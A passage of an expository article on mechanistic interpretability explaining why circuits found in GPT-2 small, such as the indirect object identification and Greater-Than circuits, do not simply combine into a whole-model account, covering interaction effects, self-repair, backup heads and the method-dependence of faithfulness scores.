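# Combining separately analysed circuits into a global account of a language model

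## Circuits, and what a whole-model account must add to them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its output. Developers design the training process but not the procedure the network learns, so researchers have to work out that procedure afterwards. For language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues, much of this work has gone into finding circuits. A circuit is a small set of the model's parts, with the connections between them, that carries out one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence.

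A circuit gives a local explanation of what the model does on one task, or sometimes on a single prompt (the text that the model receives). A global account would describe the model's computation across all its inputs and tasks. Trying to build one just by collecting enough circuits raises several problems, some of which appear even in the circuit that researchers have studied most.

### What a language model consists of

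Almost all current language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by present standards, is an example. It first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. From then on each token position has its own running sum of such vectors, which researchers call the residual stream. Every part of the model reads the sum as it stands, computes something from it and adds the result back. In simplified notation, with xᵢ for the stream as it enters layer i:

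xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (outputs of the attention heads in layer i) + (output of the MLP block in layer i)

Because the parts only add to a shared sum, a vector that one part writes early can reach any later part directly. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher the probability the model gives it of being the next token.

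Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query and compares it with a key at that position and at every earlier one. The better the match, the more weight the head gives to that position. It then takes the weighted average of the values at those positions and adds it to the stream. Researchers say a head "attends" to a word when it gives that word's position a large weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It computes a few thousand intermediate numbers, its neurons, puts each through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a combination of the results to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads. A head, an MLP block or a single neuron counts as a component when an analysis treats it as one unit.

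A model's components, the obvious units to divide it into, don't correspond well to meanings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved questions, reports that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers would rather use features as the unit. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers that its parts take on for a given input). The superposition hypothesis holds that a model can store more features than it has dimensions, provided that each feature is rarely active. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others.

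To separate overlapping features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network attached to one layer. Its encoder turns the layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has a fixed direction for each entry, multiplies each direction by its number, and adds up the results. The SAE is trained to keep this sum close to the original activations while using few non-zero entries. The learned directions form a dictionary of features, and the activations can be written as a sum of a few of these features plus an error.

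### Removing components and swapping their activations

To find out what a component does, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes its contribution by replacing its activation with zeros, an average over many prompts, or the value from another input. Activation patching is more targeted and takes the replacement from a prompt chosen for the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry information about the landmark. If the saved activations came from an Italian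 version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would show where the model represents the language of the text. The procedure misses components that do the same job in both runs, even if the model depends on them heavily.

Patching can run in either direction. A component is necessary for a behaviour if giving it its value from a changed ("corrupted") prompt breaks the behaviour in a normal run. It is sufficient if giving it its normal value restores the behaviour in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that a component can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose component C gives the right output only when A and B both carry the right signal. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but restoring only one has no effect because the other is still wrong. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, but corrupting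 only one changes nothing. A researcher who ran only the corrupting test would then conclude that neither A nor B matters. Both arrangements occur in real transformers, the second wherever heads duplicate one another's work.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the subject (here "John"). Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the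 time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task but reports only about 80% accuracy in its own set-up, so even a claim that GPT-2 small can do IOI needs to specify how performance was measured.

One way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To see whether the model does this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used path patching, which changes what one component sends to one chosen target while holding the other heads at their normal values. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

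| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, attending to the word after the first "John" with the help of the previous token heads |
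| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute little normally, and take over when an experimenter ablates the name movers |

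The evidence is uneven across the groups, but it is strong for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated a head that attended only to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads send two pieces of information, which name to avoid and which position to avoid. With each signal set to +1 when correct and −1 when inverted, the logit difference was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal. The role of the induction heads is less well understood. They were already known to continue repeated sequences, but in this circuit they supply a pointer to a position, which their known function would not have suggested. Wang and colleagues did not establish how they do this.

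Ablating all three name movers unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, began to do the copying. This tendency of other components to make up for an ablated one is called self-repair. The group of eight backup heads is somewhat arbitrary, since it consists of the heads outside the other groups whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2%. Four of them behave much like name movers, and the other four do various other things.

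### What the tests of a circuit establish

The main test is faithfulness, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is removed. Wang and colleagues removed only attention heads, replacing the outputs of those outside the circuit with averages over prompts that contain three different names, so that no name occurs twice. The logit difference dropped from 3.56 to 3.10, which gives a faithfulness of 87%. All the MLP blocks stayed in place during this test. When the researchers ablated every MLP block except the first, the logit difference went to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The 87% therefore measures the combined performance of the circuit's 26 heads and 12 MLP blocks that remain unexplained.

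A faithful circuit can also leave out parts that the model uses. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one, either looks perfectly faithful on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which checks whether removing the same heads affects the circuit and the model similarly. Let F(C) and F(M) be the average logit differences of the circuit C and the full model M. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added heads one at a time to maximise the gap, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could identify what the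 heads had in common.

Every head in the circuit also passed a test of minimality, accounting for at least 1% of the original logit difference under some choice of other heads to remove. A cut-down circuit with no backup or negative heads had a better faithfulness score than the 26-head circuit, falling short of the full model by only 0.1. But it was a poorer explanation, because it failed the completeness test even on random subsets.

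The score also depends on the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the IOI test with small changes. Ablating connections between components, rather than whole components, pushed the median score well above 100%. Scores fell when replacement values came from single prompts instead of averages, and also when ablation covered every token position instead of only those the circuit left out. Some combinations scored below zero. Even with a fixed method, scores varied enormously between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A figure like 87% is therefore partly the result of overshoots and undershoots cancelling, and is a poor measure of how well the circuit explains any one sentence.

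Miller and colleagues argue that this variation arises because different ablations test for different things, rather than from measurement noise. Replacing activations with their average over three-name prompts removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information that a name should come next. Replacing them with zeros removes both. Ablating with zeros therefore tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, while ablating with averages tests for the part that picks the right name. As they put it, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They found the same in a tiny transformer whose true mechanism is known because it was compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Swapping values between prompts preserves that information, so the connection looks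 dispensable, while setting it to zero destroys the information, so the connection looks essential.

Necessity and sufficiency also depend on the prompts. For example, a component might register only that some name occurs twice. If the corrupted prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", the component's activation hardly changes, so patching it has almost no effect. If the corrupted prompt has three different names, patching the same component can break the behaviour. Claims of necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness are therefore always relative to a particular task, set of prompts and choice of replacement activation.

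### What a global account would need

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Some goals require more understanding than others. Monitoring a model for one kind of misbehaviour may require understanding only a few components on a narrow range of prompts, whereas formal verification might require understanding how the model does all of its tasks. The review divides the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. In circuit research, a person first picks a task, usually one that is easy to define and study. Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability", and they suggest that it may be better to learn the division into tasks from the network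 itself.

A global account has to meet at least three demands that a good circuit can fail.

A whole-model account must cover all of the model's computation. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small leaves out 118 of the model's 144 attention heads and does not explain the MLP blocks. Its 26 heads are only partly explained, since they also act on text unrelated to indirect objects. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that most of the name mover heads, including the backup and negative ones, affect next-token prediction on sequences of random tokens repeated twice.

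The descriptions of the parts must also predict what the parts do together. A description of the name movers in the intact model would not predict that removing them causes a drop of only 5%. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the measured effects of single components in this same circuit need not predict the effect of patching several at once. They consider the circuit the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model. Even with correct circuits for two tasks, we would still not know what the model does on a prompt that requires both.

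A whole-model account must also hold on inputs that nobody studied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, counts transfer to held-out examples as part of strong evidence for a circuit, alongside patching that restores the behaviour, ablation that destroys it and a simpler replacement circuit that preserves it. Wang and colleagues tried a harder test than held-out examples of the same task. Since the circuit relies on spotting the duplicated name, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Predicting this weakness is a success for the circuit, although they concede that one could have found such sentences without it. But the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, a pattern absent from all the prompts behind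 the analysis, so the circuit predicted the failure without fully explaining its mechanism.

The three demands are hard to meet only if the account must be much simpler than the model. If length didn't matter, a full list of the model's weights would cover the whole model and predict all its behaviour, but it would explain nothing.

A compact statement of what stands in the way came from Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, in a short note called "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A year earlier, he wrote, he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, followed by the problem of turning understandable pieces into an understanding of the whole model. Sparse autoencoders had since made enough headway on superposition for him to ask what came next. He listed five things:

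- Missing features. Many features, perhaps most, may be too rare for a dictionary to extract, a kind of "dark matter".
- Cross-layer superposition. A feature may spread over several layers, so that no single layer shows it whole.
- Attention superposition. One attentional behaviour may spread over several heads, and one head may take part in several behaviours.
- Interference weights. Because features overlap, the weights between them include connections that do no useful work and obscure the ones that do.
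- Zooming out. Even a complete catalogue of features and connections would need turning into a picture of the model at a larger scale.

Olah was fairly optimistic about the list. Superposition had made it hard even to investigate the problems that lay behind superposition, but he thought these five need not block one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel. He offered the note as informal thoughts for colleagues, so it would be unfair to read it as complete. It starts from features and the weights between them, and has no separate entry for components that change their role when others are missing or for circuits that change with the test, although work on IOI had already revealed both.

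## Why the effects of components measured one at a time do not sum

In real models, the effect of ablating a group of components together is not the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately, and the sum is sometimes off by half or more. The difference between the joint effect and the sum is called an interaction effect. If components acted independently, there would be no interaction effects, and combining two circuits would only mean joining two lists of separately measured effects.

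Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the "Greater-Than" task, using prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. Their score was the average logit of the year endings above the starting one minus the average logit of the rest. To ablate an MLP block, they replaced its output with its average over prompts whose starting year ends in 01. Ablating the block in layer 1 (MLP1, counting from 0) lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, for a total of 0.891. Ablating both together lowered it by 1.107, and the difference of 0.216 is the interaction. Each block partly compensates when the other is ablated, so ablating either one lowers the score more if the other is already ablated.

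Ablating two components together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. For MLP0 and MLP2, the difference is 0.391. We would expect this if MLP2 uses MLP0's output, because ablating MLP0 would already remove part of MLP2's input, and ablating MLP2 as well would then do less further damage. Hanna and colleagues, who described the circuit in 2023, presented the early MLP blocks largely as a chain of this kind. Ablating the blocks in combination, which they did not do, revealed the overlap between MLP1 and MLP2.

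### The four runs behind one patching score

Interactions also affect a component's score when it is the only one ablated. A patching experiment uses a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and a component M. Information can also reach later layers without passing through M, either through the residual stream or, if M is an attention head, through the other heads in its layer. Together, these routes are M's bypass. M and its bypass can each carry values from either prompt, so there are four possible runs. In the notation below, Y is the output score, the first digit stands for the bypass and the second for M, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted.

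| Run | Bypass | M | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean run | clean | clean | Y₁₁ |
| "Noising": M corrupted in a clean run | clean | corrupted | Y₁₀ |
| "Denoising": M restored in a corrupted run | corrupted | clean | Y₀₁ |
| Ordinary corrupted run | corrupted | corrupted | Y₀₀ |

Three quantities follow from these outputs:

- The natural indirect effect, NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀, is what noising measures.
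- The pure indirect effect, PIE = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀, is what denoising measures.
- The interaction, INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀, is the difference between them, so NIE = PIE + INT.

The names come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the effect of a cause among the routes it takes. Researchers who study transformers usually use noising, and they have tended to read its result as M's own contribution. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the NIE also contains INT, which can't belong to M alone because it depends on what the bypass is carrying. The full difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, Y₁₁ − Y₀₀, equals the pure effect of M, plus the pure effect of the bypass, plus INT.

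The toy circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda are the extreme cases. The output is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If M and its bypass must both be right, only Y₁₁ is 1, so the NIE is 1, the PIE is 0 and INT is +1. If either one is enough, only Y₀₀ is 0, so the NIE is 0, the PIE is 1 and INT is −1. INT is positive when M has more effect with the rest of the model at its clean values than without them, and negative when it has less.

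Both signs appear in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the corrupted prompt had three different, newly drawn names. The table lists five of the heads, labelled by layer and number (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9). Effects are changes in the logit difference.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
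|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Adding L9H9's clean output to a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Removing that output from a clean run lowers it by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels most of the effect. For L9H6, which copies the correct name, the interaction is larger than the PIE, so the head looks harmful under noising. L8H6 and L5H5 show the opposite pattern. They help keep the name movers from copying the wrong name, but restoring their signal does almost nothing in a corrupted run, where the prompt has different names and none is repeated.

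Neither ranking would have recovered the circuit. The top 26 heads by NIE include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads but omit L9H6, while the top 26 by PIE include every name mover but only one of those nine. Both rankings also average over very different prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts is larger than its mean.

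### What makes an interaction large or small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula for INT. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in what the bypass carries. Let Ψ be the function by which the later layers turn the residual stream into the output score. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and so |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which measures how sharply the function curves. H̄ is the average of that matrix over the parallelogram whose corners are the values of the stream in the four runs, and the maximum is over the same region. For example, suppose Ψ squares its input, which is a single number that starts at 0. If M alone adds 1, the output rises by 1, and if the bypass alone adds 3, the output rises by 9. If both change, the output is 4² = 16, which is 6 more than the sum of the separate effects.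 If Ψ did not curve, the separate effects would sum exactly, however large the changes were.

The bound implies that interactions should be small when the two prompts are nearly alike, and the measurements mostly fit this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of heads by NIE and by PIE, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders match. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.919 on IOI when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, 0.509 on IOI when it had three different names, and 0.513 on Greater-Than. On the last two tests, the correlations were lower in larger models. The lowest on IOI was 0.15, in GPT-2 medium, and the correlation on Greater-Than was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

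Researchers could therefore avoid most of the problem by using similar prompts, but they would miss part of the circuit. With swapped names, the interactions nearly vanish and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by NIE, not even L5H5, which ranks second with three-name prompts. These heads drop out of the ranking because they contribute almost entirely through interactions.

### Ablating several components together

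When an experimenter ablates several components at once, further interactions appear among the ablated components themselves. For a pair A and B, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction as

xINT(A, B) = (effect of ablating both) − NIE(A) − NIE(B)

For three components, the cross-interaction is whatever remains after subtracting the three single effects and the three pairwise cross-interactions. Continuing in this way gives an exact formula for any set C:

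effect of ablating C = sum of the NIEs of its members + sum of xINT(T) over every subset T with two or more members

A set of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets. Excluding the empty set and the 26 single heads leaves 2²⁶ − 27, or 67,108,837, possible cross-interactions, of which only 325 are pairs. The NIE, PIE and INT of every head don't determine any of these terms, because measuring each term requires changing several heads together.

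xINT is the effect of ablating A when B has also been ablated, minus the effect of ablating A with B in place. INT subtracts in the opposite order. It is the effect with the rest of the model clean, minus the effect with the rest corrupted. Components that back each other up therefore tend to have a negative INT but a positive xINT. When one component feeds the next in a chain, xINT is negative. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head fit this pattern, with xINT values between −0.503 and −0.004.

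The formula also works for groups, if one treats each group as a single unit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used this to explain a strange result: ablating all 144 heads costs less than ablating only the 26 in the IOI circuit. Removing the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and removing every head lowered it by 3.68. Removing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, so those heads appear to help with the task. But the cross-interaction between the two groups was −2.52, and

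4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

which matches the measured 3.68 apart from rounding. With the circuit in place, losing the other 118 heads costs 1.44. With the circuit already gone, losing them gains 1.08, because they were now pushing the model towards the wrong name. The pattern held on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd sentences can't explain it.

This result complicates explaining a model one circuit at a time. The 118 heads would remain to be explained after the IOI circuit, and whether they help or hurt on this task depends on whether that circuit is present. The exact figures depend on the method, which here replaced activations at every token position with values from a single corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues used averages over many prompts instead and found that removing the outside heads lowered the score by only about 0.46.

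There is less evidence from larger models. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports non-negligible interactions between pairs of components in different layers of a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it covers only five cases. In all five, patching the components also had clearly different effects from ablating them.

### Self-repair and backup heads

The most striking interactions come from self-repair, in which the remaining components compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues observed this in 2022 when they ablated the name movers, and McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023. Work published in 2024 identified some of the mechanisms. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so removing a large contribution can magnify the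 others. They traced another part to components that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel once the head is gone. McDougall and colleagues studied heads that suppress copying, such as the negative name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far the combined effect of the name movers and their backups departs from the sum of their separate effects. They ablated heads by zeroing their outputs, so their figures are not comparable with those of Vaidvanathan and colleagues. The intact model had a logit difference of 2.57 on Gong and Lu's prompts.

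| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the separate effects roughly add up. The excess appears only when both groups are ablated together. The effects of ablating each group on its own sum to 0.58, so the interaction between the groups accounts for the other 0.72 of the 1.30 measured when both are ablated. Gong and colleagues describe a random set of heads of the same size as approximately additive, with a ratio of joint to summed effects of about 1. They give no exact figures for this control, although it is needed to show that the excess is specific to these heads and not a result of ablating any eleven heads.

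They also measured how much each group wrote directly in favour of the correct name. The name movers contributed 2.52 in the intact model and nothing once ablated. The contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. About half of the compensation at this stage therefore came from heads that Wang and colleagues had not labelled as backups. One plausible source is the negative name mover L10H7. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that its effect changed from strongly harmful (−1.25) to mildly helpful (+0.27) after the name movers were ablated.

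To test whether the backup heads' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it did from ablating the name movers alone. Part of the repair therefore depends on the backup heads changing their outputs, not just on what they already contributed.

Redundancy can also keep individual effects from summing, even when no component changes its behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model in which several carriers feed one decision. Replacing any single carrier's value with its value from a second prompt can be enough to flip the decision, but removing any single carrier is not. In the paper's worked example, removing one carrier moves the score only half as far as a flip requires. A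 researcher would therefore conclude that every carrier controls the output or that none does, depending on whether they used patching or ablation.

Heads labelled "backup heads" also respond differently when the name movers are ablated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that behave much like name movers have about the same effect with or without the name movers. The largest changes came from two of the other backups. L10H2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2, which hurts performance in the intact model, switched from −0.36 to +0.24. Resembling a name mover is therefore a poor guide to which heads compensate for the loss of one, at least under this form of ablation.

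### Finding backups without testing every combination

Backups pose a special problem for any method that studies one component at a time in the intact model. Gong and colleagues show this with a toy example. Let q be 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is missing, and let b be the activation of a backup. Suppose the output is

q + (1 − q)b

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the derivative of the output with respect to b is zero. A component with the same activation but no connection to the output would give the same readings, so any score computed only from these readings would be the same for both. When q is 0, the output depends entirely on b.

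Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate head twice. Given a set S of heads that an analyst suspects of having backups, it computes

score of head u = (size of u's ablation effect with S removed) − (size of u's ablation effect with S present)

The size of an effect is the squared change in the model's logits, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities. The change in u's effect on the logits equals the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of S. The method measures this sum directly, without separating the interactions. For the 141 heads outside the name mover group, this takes 283 ablation runs over the set of prompts.

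Gong and colleagues measured how often the score ranks a documented backup above another head. A perfect method would do so every time and a random one half the time. Conditional co-ablation achieved 0.941, against 0.603 for ordinary ablation of single heads. This result depended on which heads were removed, falling to about 0.40 when they removed other sets of three, matched to the name movers for damage and depth. Holding the layer normalisation statistics fixed raised the original 0.941 to 0.983, and the documented backups kept about four-fifths of their growth in effect, so rescaling explains only a small part of what these heads do.

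The headline figure overstates the method's precision, since only four of its eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups. A much simpler measure, how strongly a head's activity in the intact model correlates with that of the name movers, reached 0.93 without any ablation. But that measure did worse when Gong and colleagues removed its top eight heads along with the name movers and compared the damage with that from removing the real backups. Adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation chose to the incomplete circuit also brought its response to losing the name movers closer to the full model's. The gap between the two responses, a measure of incompleteness, fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

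Outside IOI the evidence is more mixed. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the score agreed with a separate measurement of repair 11 times, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, adding the heads the method selected to an ablation always did more damage than adding random heads. The method can find what backs up a known set of heads, S, but someone has to supply S, so building a global account would also require a way to decide which sets to test.

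### Measuring synergy and redundancy separately

A single signed number for each pair of components can hide a mixed relationship. Two heads may duplicate each other in one situation and depend on each other in another, and these effects may cancel when averaged. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, propose measuring duplication and dependence separately.

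They start with a set C of other parts that are available to the model, and ask how much adding part i reduces the model's error. If L(C) is the error when only the parts in C are available, the gain is

gain(i, C) = L(C) − L(C with i added)

They compute the gain for every possible C and keep three values: the gain when i is alone, the smallest gain and the largest. Redundancy is the gain alone minus the smallest gain, or how much of i's value other parts can take away. Synergy is the largest gain minus the gain alone, or how much value other parts can add. They call the smallest gain uniqueness, since it is what i contributes alongside the least favourable set of other parts. It can be negative if i sometimes makes the output worse.

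A three-input puzzle shows what this adds. Each input is 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With all three inputs the error is 0, but if random values replace one or more of them, the output is wrong half the time, for an error of ½. Each input therefore has a gain of ½ when both others are available and no gain otherwise, which gives it a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of ½. Standard scores for pairs of inputs cannot express this three-way interaction. Some give every pair 0, as if the inputs did not interact, and others give each pair +¼ or −¼, as if two inputs could interact without the third. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only this puzzle, but a similar failure arises wherever parts interact only in groups of three or more.

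They then applied the method to ten heads of the IOI circuit, testing all 1,024 subsets. For each pair of heads, they took the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy over all choices of the other eight. Averaged by role, the results were:

| Pair of roles | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
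| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

The first two rows fit the circuit Wang and colleagues described, in which induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads and do the same job as the duplicate token heads. The name movers show substantial amounts of both, which a single signed number would have obscured.

These are extreme values, however. A synergy of 0.272 measures how strongly two heads can cooperate given the most favourable subset of the other eight, but not how often such a combination arises. The method also requires very heavy computation, since each additional head doubles the number of subsets. If researchers test only a sample, they may miss the subset of other heads that is least favourable to a given head and overestimate that head's uniqueness.

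### Whether to remove interactions or use them

Researchers disagree about how to handle interactions. Some treat them as errors. In 2020, Vig and colleagues assumed there were none after finding that the NIE and PIE were nearly equal across attention heads in their study of gender bias. Their prompts differed by a single pronoun, so the bound on INT was small, and the assumption does not carry over to prompts that differ more. More recent methods such as AtP* and GIM, which estimate component effects from gradients, include corrections for the distortions that self-repair causes.

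A global account would be much easier to build if each component had the same role regardless of what the others did. Vaidvanathan and colleagues grant that a truly modular description would have to control for interactions between components, but they argue that every practical way of doing so loses something. Ranking heads by PIE misses the induction heads, and so does choosing similar prompts. The only methods guaranteed to work would search through all combinations of components, which is infeasible for large models.

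They recommend treating an interaction as a finding, as epidemiologists do. In their example, a study of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of infection in younger people and lower it in older ones. Averaging the two groups would hide the main result. Similarly, INT can be used to sort the heads of the IOI circuit into recognisable types. Name movers and most of the backups that resemble them have a negative INT. Heads that supply signals to other heads have a positive INT and almost no PIE. Negative name movers have a positive INT and a strongly negative PIE.

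This success is less impressive because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the groups. Nobody has shown that the same patterns would reveal the roles in a circuit that was not already understood. INT also shows only that a head's effect depends on something else, not what it depends on. For example, induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, yet their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues add that where a function is spread thinly over many components, the interactions would be hard-to-interpret mixtures.

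Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have different goals. Those who want to rank components can choose between the NIE and the PIE, depending on the question. But predicting what happens when parts of two circuits change together requires the cross-interactions, which can't be obtained by correcting single-component scores. The case for keeping interactions is therefore stronger when the goal is to combine circuits. There are millions of interactions, and finding the few that matter is still an open problem.

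### Why compiled models make the problem look easier

Methods for finding circuits are easiest to check on models whose mechanism is already known. Researchers have done this with models produced by Tracr, which compiles human-written programs into transformer weights. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that these models contain few interactions. They examined 129 Tracr programs from the repository of InterpBench, a collection of test models. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

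This is because Tracr stores each of the program's variables in its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass can interact only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. Otherwise their effects add. Ordinary training does not enforce this separation between variables.

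Noising and denoising therefore give the same answer on most of these programs, and a method that scores components one at a time can do well without encountering the problem that makes it miss heads in GPT-2. A high score shows that the method works when effects add up, but gives little evidence that it works on models with backups or chains of dependent heads. The 30 programs with interactions would be a fairer test, though still easier than a trained model.

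The IOI circuit is the usual alternative, but Wang and colleagues identified its backup heads by ablating the name movers, so using those heads as the right answers favours methods that repeat this measurement. Gong and colleagues found that ranking heads by how much their direct contribution changes after the name movers are removed, much as in the original procedure, scored 0.971, higher than their own method. They therefore drew up a second list of backups, using only attention patterns, a test of whether each head copies names, and the heads' contributions in the intact model. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and ordinary ablation 0.444. The second list avoids the circularity, but it contains only five heads, three of which were also on the original list.

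## Circuits for different tasks share parts, and one task can have several circuits

Circuits in trained models mostly share parts with other circuits and vary in their parts from prompt to prompt. Circuits for unrelated tasks can consist largely of the same components, and a single task can have several circuits with almost no connections in common. This makes interactions between circuits harder to handle. If each circuit had its own parts, and the same parts on every prompt, researchers could list the parts and would only need to add how they affect one another.

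### Measuring consistency and specificity

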